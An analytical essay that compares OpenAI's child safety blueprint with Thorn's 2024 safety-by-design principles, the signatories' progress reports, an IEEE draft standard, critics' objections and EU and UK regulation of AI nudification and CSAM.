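OpenAI expressly says the guide is not a standard, but part of it binds developers because it repeats the usage policies they accept when they build on OpenAI's models. The guide's checklist of methods is optional. It gives other companies a fuller list of safeguards than the blueprint's safety-by-design section does, adding several measures such as hash matching, a visible way for users to report abuse, and a risk assessment before launch and whenever a risky feature changes.

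OpenAI could make some of that checklist compulsory by writing it into its contracts. It has a reason not to require every item, because the guide says the right controls depend on the product, and a text-only homework helper doesn't need an image classifier. But a contract could account for these differences, for example by requiring hash matching only from apps that let people upload pictures.

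### How it compares with the 2024 principles

Thorn (2024) drew up the earlier principles with All Tech Is Human and some of the companies that adopted them. The first ten companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July 2024. The group extends beyond famous chatbot makers. Civitai runs a site where people share image models, and Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios.

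There are nine principles, three for each stage of a model's life. The blueprint covers about half of the same ground.

| Stage | 2024 principles | Blueprint's advice to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Clean the training data, and address the risk of combining children with adult sexual content | None |
| Develop | Test whether models can produce abuse material, within the law | None, though OpenAI asks lawmakers to protect such tests |
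| Develop | Build in ways to tell that a picture is AI-generated | A label in reports, but no signal in the picture |
| Deploy | Combat abusive content and conduct, and let users report it | Detection, refusal, intervention and human review, but no user reports |
| Deploy | Assess models before hosting them | None |
| Deploy | Give child-safety information about each model | None |
| Maintain | Remove abusive models and "nudify" services from platforms and search results | None |
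| Maintain | Invest in research and keep safeguards effective | Continuous monitoring and adaptation |
| Maintain | Detect and remove CSAM on the company's platforms | AI-assisted detection, and detailed advice on reports to NCMEC |

The blueprint gives better guidance than the principles on what a company should do after it detects abuse. It lists what a report should include and advises companies to bundle reports by user, and the principles contain nothing as exact. The principles are much better on everything that happens before a product reaches the public.

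The two texts don't conflict, and the blueprint doesn't release OpenAI from its earlier promises, including the one to clean its training data. But a state legislator who read only the blueprint would learn a good deal about CyberTipline reports and nothing about training data.

The 2024 commitments also differ from the blueprint in that signatories made promises about their own conduct, whereas most of the blueprint is advice to others. This could matter in court, because US consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public about what they do. A company that promises to clean its training data and then doesn't risks breaking that law, a risk it wouldn't run by merely ignoring OpenAI's advice.

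Companies can narrow a shared pledge when they restate it. OpenAI's announcement of the 2024 pledge listed eight points instead of nine, leaving out responsible hosting, which includes assessing a company's own models before release. It also replaced the principle on removing abusive models and nudify services with a commitment to remove new AI-generated CSAM from OpenAI's platform. OpenAI said it was committing to the principles as Thorn had set them out, so the full list presumably still applies, but someone who read only OpenAI's version wouldn't know what the full list included.

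### What the companies reported after a year

The signatories also agreed to publish their progress. According to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human had recommended a report every three months, but some companies would agree only to annual ones. Only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted quarterly reports. OpenAI and the other large developers chose annual reports.

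The first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025, and Thorn announced it in October 2025. Companies could either point to transparency reports they had already published or answer a survey about what they had done, and some did both. Thorn didn't audit any of this information. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their actions with their promises on some or all of the principles, and Thorn then listed whatever was "Not Yet Implemented".

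Thorn published such gaps for four companies. These are some of them.

| Company | Gap in the year to April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Civitai | Didn't assess newly uploaded models for the ability to produce abuse material before hosting them |
| Invoke | Didn't scan uploads or finished images for CSAM in its hosted product |
| Metaphysic | Hadn't made red teaming for abuse material a consistent part of development |
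| Mistral AI | Didn't check its hosted models' output for abuse material, and hadn't confirmed what safeguards its outside supplier of image models used |

The report has no gap analysis for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic on training, release and the removal of harmful tools, but that doesn't mean they have no gaps. A year after promising to detect and remove CSAM from its training data, Anthropic reported that it was still setting up hash matching to do so. Thorn would presumably have listed that as a gap if it had done the comparison. The companies with published gaps may simply be the ones that allowed an outside review.

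In its one-sentence entry on training data, OpenAI says that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data. It doesn't give a method, an error rate or the amount removed. Other companies gave more detail on some points. Google reported writing more than 19,000 test prompts for child safety and evaluating over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Anthropic reported 859 instances of CSAM in what users submitted, all of which it sent to NCMEC. OpenAI does publish its NCMEC totals elsewhere.

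OpenAI gave Thorn more detail about its current products. It said that people review every flagged image and video, even when the file matches the hash of known CSAM. It also said that ChatGPT search blocks web pages on an IWF list, and that its staff had investigated nudify sites to keep them out of search results. Neither search measure is in the blueprint, so by its own account OpenAI does more than it recommends to other companies.

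The numbers companies did supply need careful reading. Mistral AI reported auditing 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the figure refers to a general filter for sexual content. Such a filter can miss CSAM, which often looks different from commercial pornography. It can also miss sexualised pictures of clothed children.

*Safety by Design* (2025), the charity Thorn's summary of the year, highlights hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and millions of warning messages. Civitai, an image site, reported 338,292 violating prompts and about 1.7 million messages, so it may account for much of both totals. The totals also don't show how well the safeguards work, because a site that attracts more offenders will block more attempts, and the attempts that got through aren't counted. Civitai detected 191 cases of AI-generated CSAM among its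 finished images, using detectors that it rated as 75% to 80% accurate, and nobody knows how many they missed.

Thorn concludes that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously. The reports can't establish that because they don't compare these companies with similar ones that did nothing. They do show that the pledge led some companies to admit publicly what they hadn't finished, which is more than the blueprint has produced so far.

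Six months before the blueprint, Thorn also drew lessons that OpenAI could have used in it. Thorn said hotlines and companies should record, when they know, whether material is AI-generated, AI-manipulated or unaltered. OpenAI's labels have no category for unaltered material. Thorn also said companies had no meaningful safeguards to stop people from using coding tools to build nudify apps, or AI agents to automate sextortion. OpenAI sells coding tools and agents, but the blueprint doesn't discuss either risk.

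### Other texts that could become the standard

The blueprint also has newer competitors, including a safety protocol that Thorn (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute released in December 2025. The protocol is for developers, model hosts and others, and covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation. Thorn says such technical standards allow outsiders to audit companies.

The most formal candidate is a draft standard on safety by design from IEEE, the engineering body whose standards include Wi-Fi. IEEE authorised the project in March 2024, and the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot. Michael Simpson, who wrote the progress report with Portnoff, chairs the group. The draft covers development, deployment and maintenance for every kind of output, whether or not a company releases its model openly. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for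 Children* still lists it with a "P", which marks a standard in development.

If IEEE approves the draft, it will, unlike the blueprint, have gone through a formal process that no single AI company controls. It will still be voluntary. IEEE calls it a "recommended practice", which consists mostly of "should" statements, whereas a full IEEE standard uses "shall" to set requirements.

### Who supports the blueprint, and who has adopted it

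OpenAI received comments from NCMEC, Thorn and the Attorney General Alliance, which brings together state attorneys general, companies and non-profits. These organisations know the subject well, and their involvement makes it more likely that the advice on reporting meets investigators' needs, though their support is narrower than it first appears.

Karen White, who runs the Alliance, called the blueprint "highly valuable". NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, said the centre was encouraged to see companies like OpenAI reflect on more responsible design. She praised the effort without committing NCMEC to the text. Thorn gave feedback, but neither the paper nor the announcement includes a statement from it.

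The Alliance isn't a neutral judge either, because OpenAI is the industry co-chair of its AI task force. The other co-chairs are Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the two attorneys general who wrote the foreword. The warmest endorsements therefore came from a group that OpenAI helps to lead, a role it discloses in the blueprint.

No other AI developer appears among the blueprint's contributors or endorsers, and none seems to have publicly adopted it since. Thorn's principles, by contrast, have influenced at least one developer that didn't sign them, the video company Runway. A month after the blueprint came out, McDowell described Runway's approach as closely aligned with the principles, which "set an industry standard", and didn't mention the blueprint. One company's blog post can't show what the rest of the industry thinks, but if the blueprint were a real standard, one would expect similar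 statements about it, and there are none.

OpenAI may have more influence through its software than through the blueprint itself. Newsroom America reports that the company has engaged the Tech Coalition to help share access to its free CSAM classifier, which also works inside ROOST's review console, Coop. A small company that uses the classifier with Coop can detect CSAM, queue it for human reviewers and report it to NCMEC. The company would then be following several of the blueprint's recommendations, even if its staff had never read the document.

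Free software could matter more than any endorsement, because cost and difficulty keep many companies from doing child-safety work. ROOST writes that thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing to child-safety hotlines. It thinks many of them are willing but lack the tools. ROOST makes such tools, so it naturally favours this explanation. Some providers may just not want to look, but if the software is free, they can no longer blame a lack of tools.

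Coop also encourages developers to publish model cards, which could become standard practice. It includes a space for a model card for every outside tool, and users see empty fields if the developer hasn't published one. OpenAI has filled in its card, including weaknesses, but so far no other developer of these classifiers has followed its example. Rodriguez and colleagues hope that sharing this kind of information will help the field agree on common measurements.

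However, a company can use OpenAI's classifier without adopting OpenAI's policy. The companies that tried it before launch made no commitments to OpenAI, including on refusals, throttling or monitoring, and a company can stop using the tool whenever it likes.

OpenAI adopted other companies' practice when it joined Lantern, the Tech Coalition's signal-sharing programme. Meta, a founding member, had already begun sharing signals about nudify apps by the time of Thorn's 2025 report. In the blueprint, OpenAI recommends information sharing in general terms without mentioning Lantern, so joining it is a good sign that the company acts on its own advice. Much of the cooperation it recommends existed before the blueprint.

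### What critics say

Jackson and Brown call for specific commitments and accountability, which is the fairest test of the blueprint. Its reporting advice is reasonably specific, but its safety-by-design advice is not, since it sets no targets.

OpenAI has voluntarily published its classifier's weaknesses since the blueprint came out, but it chose what to disclose and when, and a company with worse results could disclose nothing. OpenAI's defenders could reply that a policy paper isn't the place to set up an inspection body.

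The children's advocacy group Fairplay was much harsher. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), issued on launch day, its director Josh Golin accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of offering "half-measures" to quiet public anger. Golin said the blueprint ignores many harms chatbots can do to children, including unhealthy attachment, sexual or romantic roleplay, suicide and violence against others.

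Most of this is unfair as a complaint about scope. The blueprint is about people who use AI to exploit children sexually, and a paper on that subject doesn't need to cover suicide too. OpenAI deals with self-harm, roleplay and several of Golin's other concerns in separate rules for teenage ChatGPT users, which it published four months earlier.

The complaint about roleplay is stronger. A chatbot that plays an adult and engages a child sexually is close to the blueprint's subject, and in 2025 Thorn listed such chatbots alongside nudify apps as abusive tools that search engines should make harder to find. OpenAI's teen rules don't solve this problem for the rest of the industry, because they govern only OpenAI's models. If the blueprint is meant to show other companies how to protect children from sexual exploitation, it should cover chatbots that engage children sexually.

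Golin also urged OpenAI to "get out of the way" of state laws that would hold it accountable, such as the People-First Model Chatbot Bill. Fairplay's statement gives no evidence that OpenAI has obstructed that bill. But the blueprint gives some support to the underlying concern, because the state laws it proposes would place new duties on offenders and none on AI companies. OpenAI says it does not want to weaken existing obligations, though a critic could answer that Fairplay considers those obligations too weak.

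### What binding rules add

The 2024 principles are voluntary and don't apply to companies that haven't signed them. xAI isn't a signatory, and neither Thorn nor the signatories could force it to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised pictures of people in January 2026.

Regulators did have some power over the social network X, where people were using Grok, and X had to answer to the British regulator Ofcom whether or not it had signed anything. That month Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Public outrage and pressure from other governments were also building, so it is impossible to say how much the British investigation contributed.

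The scandal also exposed a weakness in platform laws, which mostly cover how a service handles illegal content once people can share it there. The EU has since added a rule for the AI systems themselves. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI nudification apps and also covers AI-generated CSAM. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

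A company that offers its system in the EU can't opt out of this ban. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, whichever is higher for a large company. The ban is only days old, so regulators have no record of enforcing it yet. It will also do little to stop offenders who run downloaded models at home.

Europe also has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Thorn, which contributed to the code, says it requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. The Act's legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code, so companies have a practical reason to follow it that they don't have with the blueprint.

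ROOST warns that if governments tighten regulation without improving the available tools, only established companies may be able to comply. A strict law could therefore help OpenAI, as an established company, against smaller rivals. Legislators could reduce this problem by tying duties to risk, as OpenAI's developer guide does, and by giving small firms time to install free tools before penalties apply.

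Law and voluntary practice also depend on each other. A regulator judging whether a company took adequate precautions needs to know what careful companies do, and documents like the blueprint can describe that. A legislature could turn OpenAI's advice on CyberTipline reports into a legal requirement with little rewriting. Before doing the same with the safety-by-design section, it would have to decide how well a filter must perform, how the company should measure that, and who may inspect the results.
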